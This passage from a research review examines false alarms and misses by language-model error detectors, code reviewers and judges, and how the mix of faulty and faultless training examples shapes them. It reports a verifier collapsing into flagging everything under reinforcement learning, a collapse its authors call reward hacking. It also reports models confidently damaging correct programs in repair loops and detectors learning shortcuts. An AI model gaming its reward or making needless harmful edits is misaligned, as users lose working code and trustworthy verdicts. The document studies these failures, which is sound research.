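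Results for hardware designs are similar. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of correct and buggy modules in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Eleven models missed at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, while false-alarm rates ranged from 1.8% to 58.8%. Together, the models produced 325 false alarms and 59 misses, and about half of the misses came from Llama 3.3 70B.

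The models differed widely on the same modules with the same prompt. GPT-4.1 raised 67 false alarms and missed two buggy modules, whereas Claude Haiku 5.5 raised two false alarms and missed four. GPT-4.1 had a very low threshold for flagging a module, while Claude Haiku 5.5's was nearly neutral. Over-flagging is therefore common among untrained detectors but not inherent to language models.

### Running the proposed fix as a test

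A model that rejects a program and proposes a fix supplies something that a computer can check. Jin and Chen built a filter that runs both versions on the test set's own tests and on extra inputs that GPT-4o generates from the requirement. There are four outcomes:

- **Both versions pass and give the same outputs.** The fix changed nothing that matters, so the filter withdraws the flag.
- **The original passes and the fix fails.** The fix broke a working program, so the filter withdraws the flag.
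- **The original fails and the fix passes.** The flag stands.
- **Both fail.** The model judges again, up to twice, with the failed tests in view. If this settles nothing, the flag stands.

Average false alarms fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. Misses rose slightly in most cases. For Claude on HumanEval, false alarms fell from 46.0% to 8.7% and misses rose from 1.9% to 3.1%, raising d′ from about 2.2 to 3.2. (The starting rates differ somewhat from those in the first table, where Claude's is 36.0%.) A threshold shift could not produce this increase in d′, but running the programs can, because it gives the filter evidence that the model did not have.

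These gains are partly circular, since the filter runs the same tests that are supposed to define a correct program. A team that already has such tests needs a reviewer less. Farrag therefore tried the filter with only the examples printed in the requirement, which any reviewer could run. It worked equally well, lowering false alarms on the Python programs from 12.5% to 8.6% while misses rose from 0.8% to 1.2%.

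The filter withdrew 62 of 195 flags, a smaller share than in the original study. One reason is that many of the remaining flags were right. In 64 cases the fix and the "correct" program gave different outputs on an input that the requirement allows, and in 57 of these the requirement supported the fix. Just showing the reviewer the results of the printed examples helped much less, lowering false alarms by 1.5 points before the final correction of the labels and having no clear effect after it.

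### Repairing and damaging programs in a loop

False alarms do more harm when a model acts on them. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) repeatedly asked a model to fix bugs in the same program, giving it no record of earlier rounds. They took 40 human-written C++ submissions for each of 20 competitive programming problems and used hidden tests to check whether each version was correct. The models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, either made one edit per round or rewrote the whole file.

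Let a be the repair rate, the probability that a round turns a faulty program into a correct one. Let b be the damage rate, the probability that it turns a correct program into a faulty one (not the base rate, as in the precision formula). If a share p of the programs is correct before a round, the share afterwards is

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

The share stops changing when this equals p, which happens when pb = (1 − p)a, so the long-run share of correct programs is a/(a + b). The last column of the table gives this value, calculated from the measured rates for models that always chose the most probable output.

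| Model | Edits | Program at the start | a | b | a/(a + b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Single | Correct | 0.062 | 0.293 | 17% |
| | Single | Faulty | 0.023 | 0.261 | 8% |
| | Whole file | Correct | 0.040 | 0.165 | 20% |
| | Whole file | Faulty | 0.101 | 0.073 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Single | Correct | 0.041 | 0.424 | 9% |
| | Single | Faulty | 0.004 | 0.440 | 1% |
| | Whole file | Correct | 0.016 | 0.099 | 14% |
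| | Whole file | Faulty | 0.019 | 0.063 | 23% |

At the rates in the first row, if every program started out correct, only 27% would be correct after five rounds. Damage exceeded repair in every row except the one where Gemini rewrote whole files that were faulty at the start.

The long-run share is only a guide, because many loops stop before they reach it and others repeat a cycle. A loop can stop early, for example, when the model finds no bug or its edit does not match the code. In one loop that repeated, Gemini changed a length from l − k + 1 to l − k and changed it back in the next round, with a confident reason each time.

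Second, the formula assumes that the chance of repair depends only on whether a program is faulty now, but it also depends on the program's history. Gemini's repair rate with single edits was 0.062 for programs that had started out correct and 0.023 for those that had started out faulty, probably because undoing a recent bad edit is easier than finding the original author's mistake.

The comparison of a and b also overstates how readily the models see errors, because almost any wrong change can break a program, while repairing one requires the right change. The models saw only the program, not the problem it was meant to solve, so they had to guess what counted as a bug. Both models are also small and well behind those of late 2026.

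Wang-Lin and colleagues then looked for a way to directly control how readily Qwen edits, using its internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading. They averaged the activations for programs that Qwen classified as buggy with more than 90% probability, then subtracted the average for programs that it classified as correct with the same confidence. They could add the resulting steering vector to the activations in one layer, or subtract it from them, as the model ran.

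Subtracting half the vector stopped the loop at once, which preserved every correct program and repaired no faulty one. Adding half of it produced slightly more rounds of editing, but many edits failed because they referred to code that was not in the file. In tiny examples, adding the vector also made Qwen report a "deprecated namespace" in a correct program that prints "Hello, World!", while subtracting it made Qwen accept a program that prints "Hello, Word!", a typo it normally caught.

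A change of threshold would produce this result, and that explanation makes sense because the vector was made from Qwen's own verdicts rather than from whether the programs were faulty. But the experiment does not show that sensitivity stayed the same, because a detector that never flags anything has a detection rate and a false-alarm rate of zero, whatever its sensitivity. Measuring both rates at several smaller doses of the vector would show whether the model moves along a single ROC curve.

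### Judges that accept wrong answers

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) reports the opposite tendency. It tested 16 small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, as judges of other models' answers to questions in maths, science and general reasoning. Each judge saw the question, the reference answer and a model-written solution, and had to say whether the solution was correct. The best judge, Phi-4, agreed with an automatic scoring program 89.55% of the time when it gave a one-word verdict.

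In 60–65% of their errors, the top three judges accepted a wrong answer, and in the rest they rejected a right one. The miss rate (the share of wrong solutions accepted) and the false-alarm rate (the share of right solutions rejected) also depend on how many solutions were wrong. At Phi-4's error rate of 10.45%, about 6.5% of all verdicts would be misses and 4% false alarms. If a fifth of the solutions were wrong, the miss rate would be about 33% and the false-alarm rate 5%. If half were wrong, the rates would be 13% and 8%. The miss rate is higher than the false-alarm rate unless more than about 60% of the solutions were wrong, which is unlikely because the two models that wrote them correctly answered 95% and 82% of the questions in GSM8K, one of the maths sets.

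Laddha and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-3B judged maths solutions less accurately when it reasoned at length. Its errors were concentrated on solutions with partly correct reasoning and a wrong final answer, where it followed the plausible steps and accepted the conclusion.

Some of the apparent leniency may come from the scoring. The strongest judges all score about 88% on ARC-Easy and just under 80% on HellaSwag, both multiple-choice sets, whether or not they reason first. Laddha and colleagues attribute the low HellaSwag scores to the need for common sense, but these judges could see the answer key and reached 98% on GSM8K, so comparing two answers should have been easy. The scoring program marks a solution as wrong whenever it cannot find the final answer in the text, so some of the "wrong" answers that the judges accepted may have been right.

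### Why the studies disagree

Telling a model that work is faulty can make it damage good work. Farrag cites a study in which agents did this in six kinds of task, including coding. Presupposing an error can also make over-flagging worse, but neutral wording still produces many false alarms. Jin and Chen asked whether the code satisfied the requirement, Mahmud offered the choices "correct", "buggy" and "abstain", and Wang-Lin and colleagues told the model in their single-edit prompt that the program "may or may not contain bugs".

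A general tendency to answer "no" could also explain some of the flags in the study by Jin and Chen, where "NO" meant that the program was faulty. They did not ask the reversed question, in which "no" would mean that the program was correct. This tendency cannot be the whole explanation, since GPT-4.1 flagged most correct modules in Mahmud's test, where the answers were not "yes" and "no".

The wording of a judge's instructions matters most for weak models. Laddha and colleagues told judges to be lenient or strict. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 86.8% to 76.6% when it was told to be lenient, because it began to accept wrong answers with plausible reasoning. Telling Phi-4-mini to be strict lowered its accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7% when it reasoned at length, because it began to reject right answers. When Qwen3-14B gave one-word verdicts, its accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of its usual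 level under all six instructions tested.

**Asking for an explanation or a fix raises false alarms.** In the original study, asking for an explanation raised the average false-alarm rate by about 9 points, and also asking for a fix raised it by about 10 more. In Farrag's repetition, the increases were 3.4 and 1.9 points, measured before the final correction of the labels. But the request for a fix cannot be the main cause, because Mahmud explicitly told models not to repair anything and still found false-alarm rates of up to 59%.

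Models can be much more accurate when they explain their reasoning before giving a verdict. Mahmud's standard format put the verdict first and the reason second. Reversing the order and asking for step-by-step tracing of the circuit raised the accuracy of three models by 11 to 16 points, mostly by reducing false alarms. Reversing the order alone raised accuracy by 8 points on average, while tracing after the verdict did not improve accuracy.

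GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%. Its original d′ was about 1.9, so moving the threshold optimally could have raised accuracy only to about 83%. Reasoning before the verdict may therefore have improved sensitivity as well, though with 228 modules the difference could be due to chance. Asking for an explanation can help when the model uses it to reach the verdict, but it lowers the threshold when the explanation only follows the verdict.

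Models might approve other models' work more readily because it is more familiar. The correct programs in the code studies were mostly written by people, while the solutions in *SLMJury* were written by models. In Mahmud's test, reviewers missed bugs in model-written modules more often than bugs planted in the same designs. But model authorship alone does not produce leniency. The solutions in ProcessBench are also model-written, and Mazaheri and Mazaheri found that Ministral flagged 69% of the correct ones. No study here gave the same judges equally difficult correct work by people and by models, so the effect of authorship remains unknown.

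**Difficulty.** Harder tasks seem to produce more false alarms. Mahmud found the most on longer designs with several interacting parts, and the top judges in *SLMJury* wrongly rejected some competition-level solutions that used unusual notation or derivations. But difficulty does not distinguish the two groups of studies, because older models still raised many false alarms on HumanEval, which consists of short, fairly easy functions.

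The judges in *SLMJury* had the reference answer, which makes a correct solution easy to recognise, whereas code reviewers had only a requirement. A program is faulty if it fails on even one permitted input, and a reviewer can nearly always imagine an unusual input and suspect that the program fails on it. This difference could plausibly explain why code review produced more false alarms. A simple, direct test would be to give the same judges the same solutions with and without the reference answer and measure both error rates.

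## What the share of faultless examples in training teaches

Untrained models differ widely in how readily they flag errors. Training a detector sets a new threshold for flagging, which depends partly on the mix of faulty and faultless examples. A detector trained mostly on faulty work learns to treat errors as likely, so it will flag too much when most of the work it checks is sound.

### How the mix enters the probabilities

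Suppose a developer trains a detector on 1,000 solutions to problems like x² = 3x, half of them faulty. Both sides are divided by x in 40 of the faulty solutions (8%) and in 10 of the faultless ones (2%), where the case x = 0 is dealt with first. Suppose also that the detector can detect the division but not whether x = 0 was dealt with first.

Supervised fine-tuning penalises the detector by −log of the probability it gave to the correct label. If it gives these 50 solutions a probability p of being faulty, the total penalty is −40 log p − 10 log(1 − p). This is smallest at p = 40/50 = 0.80, the share of them that are faulty. With a different mix, the same division leads to a different probability:

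| Share of training set that is faulty | Faulty solutions with the division | Faultless solutions with the division | Learned probability of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 19 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 40 | 10 | 0.80 |
| 75% | 60 | 5 | 0.92 |
| 100% | 80 | 0 | 1.00 |

The division is four times as common in faulty work as in faultless work throughout, so the evidence is the same in every row. In general, let b be the share of training examples that are faulty and x be everything the detector notices about a piece of work. Among examples that look like x, the ratio of faulty to faultless ones is b · P(x | faulty) to (1 − b) · P(x | faultless). Taking logarithms gives

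learned log-odds of error = log[P(x | faulty)/P(x | faultless)] + log[b/(1 − b)].

The first term is the evidence from the work and the second is the log-odds of error in the training set. To use the detector where the base rate is different, a developer can subtract the second term and add the log-odds for the new setting. In terms of plain odds,

new odds = learned odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ training-set odds).

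If a detector trained at a 50% base rate gives a 0.80 probability of an error, the odds are 4 to 1. If only 5% of the new work is faulty, multiplying by the base-rate odds of 5 to 95 gives 4 × 5/95 = 0.21, or a probability of about 0.17. The table shows the same value for a detector trained at a 5% base rate.

This correction assumes that only the base rate changes, so that faulty and faultless work each look the same as they did in training. If the new authors are careful mathematicians who often divide by x after ruling out x = 0, the division may be as common in their faultless work as in their faulty work. In that case it is no evidence of an error, so the right probability is 0.05 and the corrected 0.17 is still too high. The correction also assumes that the detector learned the training frequencies accurately, which developers have to check separately.

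The mix also sets the threshold for verdicts. A detector that flags whenever its learned probability exceeds 50% flags when the evidence ratio exceeds (1 − b)/b. With two normal curves of equal spread, this puts the threshold at c = ln[(1 − b)/b]/d′. For the earlier detector with a d′ of 1.68, the rates would be:

| Share faulty in training | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
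| False-alarm rate | 0.5% | 7% | 20% | 43% | 82% | 100% |
| Detection rate | 18% | 57% | 80% | 93% | 99.5% | 100% |

Raising the share of faulty examples in the training set from 50% to 75% would therefore shift the threshold about as far as training did in the earlier example.

If a detector is trained only on faulty work, "there is an error" is always the correct label, so it can learn to give the right verdict without reading the work. It may still learn to locate and explain errors, because those parts of the answer vary between examples. But its verdict carries no information, and the correction cannot fix this because the odds of an error in the training set are infinite.

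### Why reinforcement learning can end in flagging everything

Suppose a share q of the training examples is faulty and each right verdict earns one point. A detector with detection rate H and false-alarm rate F earns on average

qH + (1 − q)(1 − F).

If a share q of the examples contain errors, a detector that flags everything scores q. A detector with a hit rate (H) of 0.80 and a false alarm rate (F) of 0.20 scores 0.80 whatever the mix, so at q = 0.8 it does no better than flagging everything. Lowering its threshold could raise its score to 0.86, for example at H = 0.95 and F = 0.49, but it would then flag about half of all faultless work.

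If three-quarters of the examples are faulty, a weak detector can get almost no more reward by reading the work than by flagging everything. A detector with H = 0.60 and F = 0.40 gets a reward of 0.60, compared with 0.75 for flagging everything. At its best possible threshold, it would flag 99% of faulty work and 97% of faultless work, for a reward of 0.751.

In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that a verifier trained to judge solutions to maths problems quickly came to call nearly everything "False" when about 75% of the examples were wrong solutions. Sampling right and wrong solutions 1:1 solved the problem. The verifier was part of a method called Mirror-Critique. A small model wrote critiques with the correct solution in view, and the researchers kept those whose final "True" or "False" matched the correctness of the answer. They fine-tuned the verifier on these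 critiques, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for each correct verdict.

Yang and colleagues' smaller verifier, with 1.5 billion parameters, seems to have been weak when reinforcement learning began. They used it to weight the votes of 16 candidate answers to each problem. After fine-tuning alone, the weighted vote was correct 55.5% of the time, slightly less than a plain majority vote (55.7%). After reinforcement learning on balanced data, it was correct 58.2% of the time. These figures measure how well the verifier helps to choose an answer, not how often it still flags correct solutions.

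Yang and colleagues call the collapse "reward hacking", but the reward favoured this behaviour. Their training method, GRPO, also makes the collapse hard to reverse, because once all 16 attempts at judging a correct solution output "False", there is no better attempt to reinforce.

With a balanced mix, the average reward is (H + 1 − F)/2, where H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. This equals one half plus half of Youden's J. A detector that always gives the same verdict averages 0.5, and a detector can score higher only by telling faulty work from faultless work. A developer can create the same average incentive without discarding examples by changing the points. If 75% of the examples are faulty, a correct silence should earn three points and a correct flag one.

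### Experiments that varied the mix

Three studies trained language models on critiques and varied the share of critiques that were about correct work. None reports separate detection and false-alarm rates for each mix, and two did not measure detection.

*Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to error detection. Its method, SCRIT, trains a model on its own critiques. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct criticised solutions with access to a correct reference solution, and the researchers kept a critique only if the model judged the resulting correction to be fully correct. They then trained the model to produce the same critiques without the reference. The reference mattered because the untrained model tended to approve wrong solutions ("rubber-stamping", in the paper's terms).

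Tang and colleagues used 10,000 training examples per run in the ratio experiment. They measured how often the answer was correct after the model had criticised and corrected a solution. They also computed an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on faulty and faultless solutions. The model counted as right on a faulty solution only if it located the first error to within one step and corrected it.

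| Correct : faulty solutions in training | Accuracy after correction | F1 for finding errors |
|---|---|---|
| 75 : 25 | 55.1 | 38.1 |
| 50 : 50 | 56.8 | 40.2 |
| 25 : 75 | 56.6 | 41.0 |

Training on mostly faulty solutions worked clearly better than training on mostly correct ones. Tang and colleagues suggest that faulty solutions offer more varied mistakes to learn from and force the model to look for errors. The faulty solutions could also have lowered the model's threshold for flagging an error, which helps if the model approves solutions too readily.

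The results do not show that a 25:75 split is better than an even one. The 25:75 split scored 0.8 points higher on one measure and 0.2 lower on the other. Changing only the model that wrote the training solutions moved F1 by between −1.0 and +0.7 points, so a difference of 0.8 could easily be noise. The accuracy measure also favours flagging somewhat, because it averages three tests and one of them contains only faulty solutions.

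Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, trained models to solve problems. Each model was given a problem, its own first answer and a stronger model's critique, and learned to produce an improved answer. After training, it saw only the problem. With 25,000 training examples per run, average accuracy was 39.9% when half of the first answers in the training data were correct, 38.6% when all were and 36.8% when none were.

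Kapusuzoglu and colleagues conclude that neither extreme is enough, but do not claim that an even split is always best. They also suggest that a balanced mix gives the model an "internal discriminator" between valid and invalid reasoning. Such a discriminator would matter for error detection, but the experiment measured problem-solving accuracy, which could rise for other reasons.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, also measured problem solving, after training a 7-billion-parameter model on its own critiques. They kept 1,000 critiques of wrong answers and added different numbers of critiques that confirmed right ones:

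| Critiques of right answers added | 0 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 60.8% | 61.7% | 60.7% | 60.3% | 60.8% | 60.2% | 60.2% |

The paper calls a ratio of 2:1 optimal, but results vary by only 1.5 points across all the ratios and show no clear trend. Training with no correct answers worked as well as training with 2,000. The total amount of training data also grew from one setting to the next, so the ratio was not the only thing that changed.

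A separate test by Wang and colleagues comes closer to measuring false alarms. Another model had attempted 30 competition problems and solved seven. The untrained critic changed two of the seven right answers to wrong ones, and the trained critic changed one. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that training helps the model leave correct answers alone, but the difference is a single problem. The untrained critic corrected one wrong answer and the trained critic corrected four, which is somewhat stronger evidence that the critic improved overall.

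### What a test on faulty work alone hides

The full version of SCRIT used 170,000 training examples, half on correct solutions and half on faulty ones. It raised the average F1 for finding errors from 37.8 to 45.0. It also raised average accuracy across the three tests of correction from 53.0% to 58.3%, while the same amount of training on critiques of planted errors lowered it to 49.0%.

Two of these tests together provide indirect evidence about false alarms. One contains only faulty solutions, and the other contains roughly equal numbers of correct and faulty ones. Both come from *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark by much of the same team. It scores the final answer after the critic has corrected the solution or left it alone, so a critic that approved everything would score about 50% on the balanced test.

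Neither paper reports the score on correct solutions, so the last column of the table gives a value inferred by doubling the balanced score and subtracting the faulty-only score. This assumes that the faulty solutions in the two tests are equally hard.

| Test set | Faulty only: before → after | Balanced: before → after | Correct solutions, inferred: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-STEM | 27.4 → 50.7 | 42.1 → 64.7 | 57 → 79 |
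| ARC-Challenge | 80.6 → 86.7 | 85.2 → 90.1 | 90 → 94 |
| GSM8K | 79.5 → 88.3 | 88.3 → 94.1 | 97 → 100 |
| OlympiadBench | 19.5 → 27.0 | 44.6 → 46.4 | 70 → 66 |
| College Math | 27.6 → 32.6 | 50.9 → 50.5 | 74 → 68 |
| MATH | 51.1 → 66.0 | 72.0 → 75.7 | 93 → 85 |
| Minerva Math | 15.7 → 23.4 | 47.1 → 45.6 | 79 → 68 |
| GPQA | 16.3 → 25.3 | 31.1 → 29.5 | 46 → 34 |

SCRIT improved on faulty solutions in all eight sets, but on correct solutions it seems to have improved in three and become worse in five. The largest apparent loss is on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the balanced test has 95 correct and 95 faulty solutions. The score on faulty solutions rose by nine points, which should have raised the balanced score by about 4.5 points if the critic had treated correct solutions as before. Instead, the balanced score fell by 1.6 points.

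The comparison with OpenAI's o1-mini does not depend on this calculation. On the faulty-only GPQA test, o1-mini scored 26.3 and SCRIT 25.3, so they look almost equally good. On the balanced test, o1-mini scored 45.3 and SCRIT 29.5, both less than they would have scored by approving everything.

The size of the GPQA loss is very uncertain. The untrained model scored 26.8 on the balanced GPQA test in the original *RealCritic* experiments, but 31.1 in the SCRIT paper. With the lower figure, the inferred score on correct solutions falls only from 37 to 34. The losses on the four harder maths sets depend less on which paper's figures are used for the untrained model, since those differ by at most 1.5 points.

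A lower score on correct solutions is also only a rough measure of false alarms. The test misses a false alarm when the critic wrongly flags a solution but still ends with the right answer. *RealCritic* also chose correct solutions from weaker models where it could, because their reasoning is more often ambiguous or wrong. Some of the critic's objections may therefore have been justified, even when its new answer was wrong.

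These losses appeared even though the training set was balanced, so balance alone does not prevent false alarms on faultless work. Before training, the model approved too much faulty work. Training may have made it more likely to report errors on every kind of problem, but better at telling faulty work from faultless work on only some. Dong and colleagues found that pattern in decisions about using tools.

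Averages can hide such losses too. Tang and colleagues cite the science results as evidence that training on maths carries over to other subjects. On the balanced tests, the average over the three science sets rose from 52.8 to 61.4, but the whole gain came from MMLU-STEM and ARC-Challenge. A version trained on 10,000 critiques of science problems reached 67.4.

### What grammar correction found earlier

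Researchers who build grammar correctors have dealt with the same problem for longer. A grammar corrector should leave a correct sentence unchanged, so a needless change is a false alarm. Researchers usually report precision, the share of changes that are right, and recall, the share of errors that the system corrects. The usual summary score, F0.5, gives precision more weight because wrong corrections annoy users more than missed errors do.

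A system that learns mainly from mistakes can flag many correct words. *Automating rule generation for grammar checkers* (2012), an early example, derived rules from a collection of errors, including words that people confuse with each other. The simplest method flagged almost every occurrence of such a word. In one test it found all the errors, but its precision was 0.34%, or about 300 flags for each real error. More training data did not help.

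The later paper *Approaching Neural Grammatical Error Correction as a Low-Resource Machine Translation Task* (2018) removed correct sentences from its training data until the error rate matched that of a standard test set. Removing them helped because about 6% of the words in one training collection originally contained errors, compared with about 15% in the test set. The combined system achieved the best results of any neural system on that benchmark at the time.

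A system tuned in this way may do badly where errors are rare. *Grammatical Error Correction in Low Error Density Domains* (2020) tested two existing systems on several kinds of text and varied the share of faulty sentences by adding or removing correct ones. Recall stayed the same but precision changed greatly, as the earlier precision formula predicts. Precision also differed between kinds of text with the same share of faulty sentences, so the correction for a new base rate would not have been enough to move a system from one kind of text to another.

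Other researchers kept the training mix unchanged and adjusted the system after training. *A Simple but Effective Classification Model for Grammatical Error Correction* (2018) trained a separate classifier for each of five types of error. The system made a correction only when the classifier's probability exceeded a threshold for that type, such as 0.9.

The order of the examples can also serve as a control. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) split the last stage of training in two. The model trained first on faulty texts only, to learn to correct errors, and then on correct texts only, to learn when to leave text alone. The second step used a lower learning rate, so each example changed the model less. Changing the learning rate or the number of correct texts in this step trades recall for precision.

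Adding faultless examples to training could make a detector miss more errors if it starts from a model that already tends to accept ungrammatical text. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, tested over 50 models on sentences in 30 languages and found that they mostly erred in this way. The best model's verdicts had a correlation of only 0.36 with the correct labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Linguists had selected the sentences to be hard for leading models, which may have made misses more common than they are in ordinary text.

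### Balance, match the expected rate or correct afterwards

A developer who expects 5% of work to be faulty could train a detector on a set that is 5% faulty, on a balanced set, or on a balanced set with the probabilities corrected afterwards. If the detector learned perfectly from any mix, the first and third options would give identical verdicts. In practice, they differ in what the detector can learn from a limited number of examples.

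Matching the training mix to the forecast base rate of errors is simple, and the detector's probabilities need no correction if the forecast is right. But at a base rate of 5%, 10,000 examples would include only 500 faulty ones, which may be too few to cover the many ways in which work can go wrong. Reinforcement learning could also collapse into never flagging anything, since that would score 0.95. The forecast may also soon be out of date, because the base rate will keep falling if the detector checks the work of a generator that keeps improving.

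A balanced training set provides plenty of faulty and faultless examples, and a detector that always gives the same verdict is right on only half of them. But where errors are rare, a detector trained on such a set flags too much work unless its output is corrected for the base rate. At a base rate of 5%, the detector with H = 0.80 and F = 0.20 has a precision of 17%. After correction, it flags only work that is more likely than not to be faulty, which raises its precision to 67%, but it catches only 18% of the errors. If misses do more harm than false alarms, the threshold should be lower.

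Balancing can also waste data. Tang and colleagues had 342,000 usable critiques but trained on only 170,000 to keep the two kinds equal in number. In supervised training, a developer could instead use all the examples and correct for their mix, provided neither kind is very scarce. The evidence from the ratio experiments is too weak to justify discarding half the data to reach exactly 50%.

Correcting afterwards requires an estimate of the new base rate. If H and F are known from a labelled test and a share s of the new work gets a flag, then s = bH + (1 − b)F, so

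b = (s − F)/(H − F).

If a detector with H = 0.80 and F = 0.20 flags 23% of new work, the estimated base rate is 5%. This estimate is very sensitive to small errors in F. If the false-alarm rate on the new work is actually 21%, the estimate falls to 3.4%.

The base-rate formula also needs a probability, but reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts does not teach the detector to estimate one. Suppose an error is 70% likely and the detector outputs "error" in a share s of its attempts. Its average reward is 0.7s + 0.3(1 − s), which is highest when s is 1. Training therefore pushes the detector towards always giving the more likely verdict, so the share of attempts that flag an error will overstate how likely the error is. Yang and colleagues take 16 verdicts on each solution and use the share of "True" verdicts as a score. This score can rank solutions, but it should not be used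 as the probability in the base-rate formula.

For most detectors, it is safest to train on plenty of both faultless and faulty work, then choose the threshold on labelled work from the setting where the detector will be used. Nie and colleagues set their threshold this way, using the false-alarm rate on valid solutions. This method does not require the scores to be probabilities, or faultless work to look as it did in training, but it needs enough work known to be faultless, which is hard to obtain for difficult proofs and large programs.

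## Planted errors, natural errors and work wrongly labelled faultless

A good mix of examples helps only if the labels are accurate and the detector learns to recognise the errors themselves. Developers can plant as many errors as they want in sound work, or collect natural errors, which somebody first has to find. The examples they label faultless are usually work in which nobody has found an error, or solutions whose final answer matches a reference.

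### Learning to spot tampering

Suppose a developer changes step 2 of solution A from x(x − 3) = 0 to x(x + 3) = 0 and leaves the rest alone, so step 3 still gives x = 0 or x = 3. A student who made the same slip would then write x = 0 or x = −3. A detector can catch the planted error by checking whether step 3 follows from step 2, but that check would miss the student's error.

The worry is that a detector will learn the marks of tampering instead of the error. The argument runs as follows:

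1. Someone has edited every faulty example and none of the faultless ones.
2. Editing leaves traces that have nothing to do with whether the work is valid, such as a change of style.
3. In training, these traces predict the label as well as the errors do, so a detector that relies on them earns just as much reward.
4. The traces are easier to learn than checking the work.
5. Natural errors lack the traces, while sound work that its author has revised may have them.

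If these premises hold, the detector will score well on planted errors, miss natural ones and raise false alarms on revised work. The fourth premise is the least certain, because a strong model may find it easier to check a line of algebra than to notice that someone has edited it.

Some planted errors can only teach a detector to recognise traces of the edit. Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, give an example in which radiologists changed a report to place a 12 mm lesion in the left frontal lobe instead of the right. Unless another sentence mentions the side, the altered report reads like a correct report about a different patient, so its content gives no sign of the error.

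A test for this needs four kinds of work. A harmless edit could reword step 2 of solution A as "take out the common factor x".

| Test work | A detector that finds errors | A detector that finds tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Faultless, untouched | Silent | Silent |
| Faultless, harmlessly edited | Silent | Flags |
| Planted error | Flags | Flags |
| Natural error | Flags | Silent |

Comparing a detector's performance on planted and natural errors is not enough to show whether it relies on signs of editing, because the natural errors may be harder to find. Testing it on faultless work with harmless edits provides the control. One remedy is to have the same person or model that planted the errors make harmless edits to the faultless training examples too, so that signs of editing no longer predict the label.

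### When natural errors replace planted ones

He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, tested a detector for Python bugs in which the programmer had used the wrong variable. They had trained it on equal numbers of sound functions and copies with a randomly planted bug, and it was almost perfect on new planted bugs. When natural bugs from GitHub replaced the planted ones in the test, its detection rate fell by 56 points and its precision by 7. When they also added a large amount of sound code, precision fell to 3%.

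Fewer true flags could explain the small drop in precision without any extra false alarms, and the collapse to 3% is the effect of a low base rate. Training on planted bugs therefore seems mainly to have made this detector miss more bugs. A likelier explanation than tampering is that planted bugs are easier to spot, because a randomly chosen variable is often conspicuously wrong, while a natural bug is one that a programmer overlooked. Swapping one variable name for another leaves little trace of style for a detector to learn.

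Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, show that training on even realistic planted errors may not teach models to notice natural ones. They trained three small models to notice and correct errors in worked multiplications and 4×4 sudokus. For multiplication, they imitated the models' own mistakes so closely that at least 95% of sampled natural errors appeared, digit for digit, among 10,000 planted errors for the same step. Yet Gemma 3 noticed 83% of planted errors and 20% of natural ones. For Qwen2.5, the figures were 100% and 78% on multiplication, and 94% and 8% on sudoku.

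Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to context. They planted errors at random steps, but a model's own errors depend on the problem. The natural errors also came from a copy of the same base model, so they probably fell on steps that the model was also bad at checking. This shared weakness can't be the whole explanation, because the training also failed where checking a step was much easier than producing it. The experiment did not test errors from another model, on which a detector might do better. It also did not count needless corrections, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

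### CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT on planted bugs because many of ChatGPT's answers contain no severe problem, and because people struggle to judge a critique when they don't know what it should have found. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one as if they had caught it in a code review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this rule.

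The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one based on the contractor's description. The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the planted bug, invented a problem or contained a nitpick, and how good it was overall. CriticGPT's reward came from a model trained to predict the overall ranking.

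The instructions favoured accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques without nitpicks, so invented problems should have lowered the reward. But contractors agreed with each other more about whether a critique had caught the planted bug than about whether it had invented a problem. The reward was therefore probably a more reliable measure of detections than of false alarms.

The training also used little faultless work. McAleese and colleagues describe most of the data as tampered, although the totals and average lengths in their appendix imply about 7,300 tampered answers and 5,700 unmodified ones. Nobody had established that the unmodified answers were faultless. Critics trained without any tampered code did much worse, perhaps because contractors disagreed more about critiques of code with no known bug.

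To check that the planted bugs were not too obvious, the researchers trained separate models to predict whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. Small models struggled, and larger ones did better. This check doesn't show whether the larger models were detecting the bugs themselves or other signs of editing. On the 10% of cases where the largest model was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time, which suggests that they did not depend on the same clues as that model.

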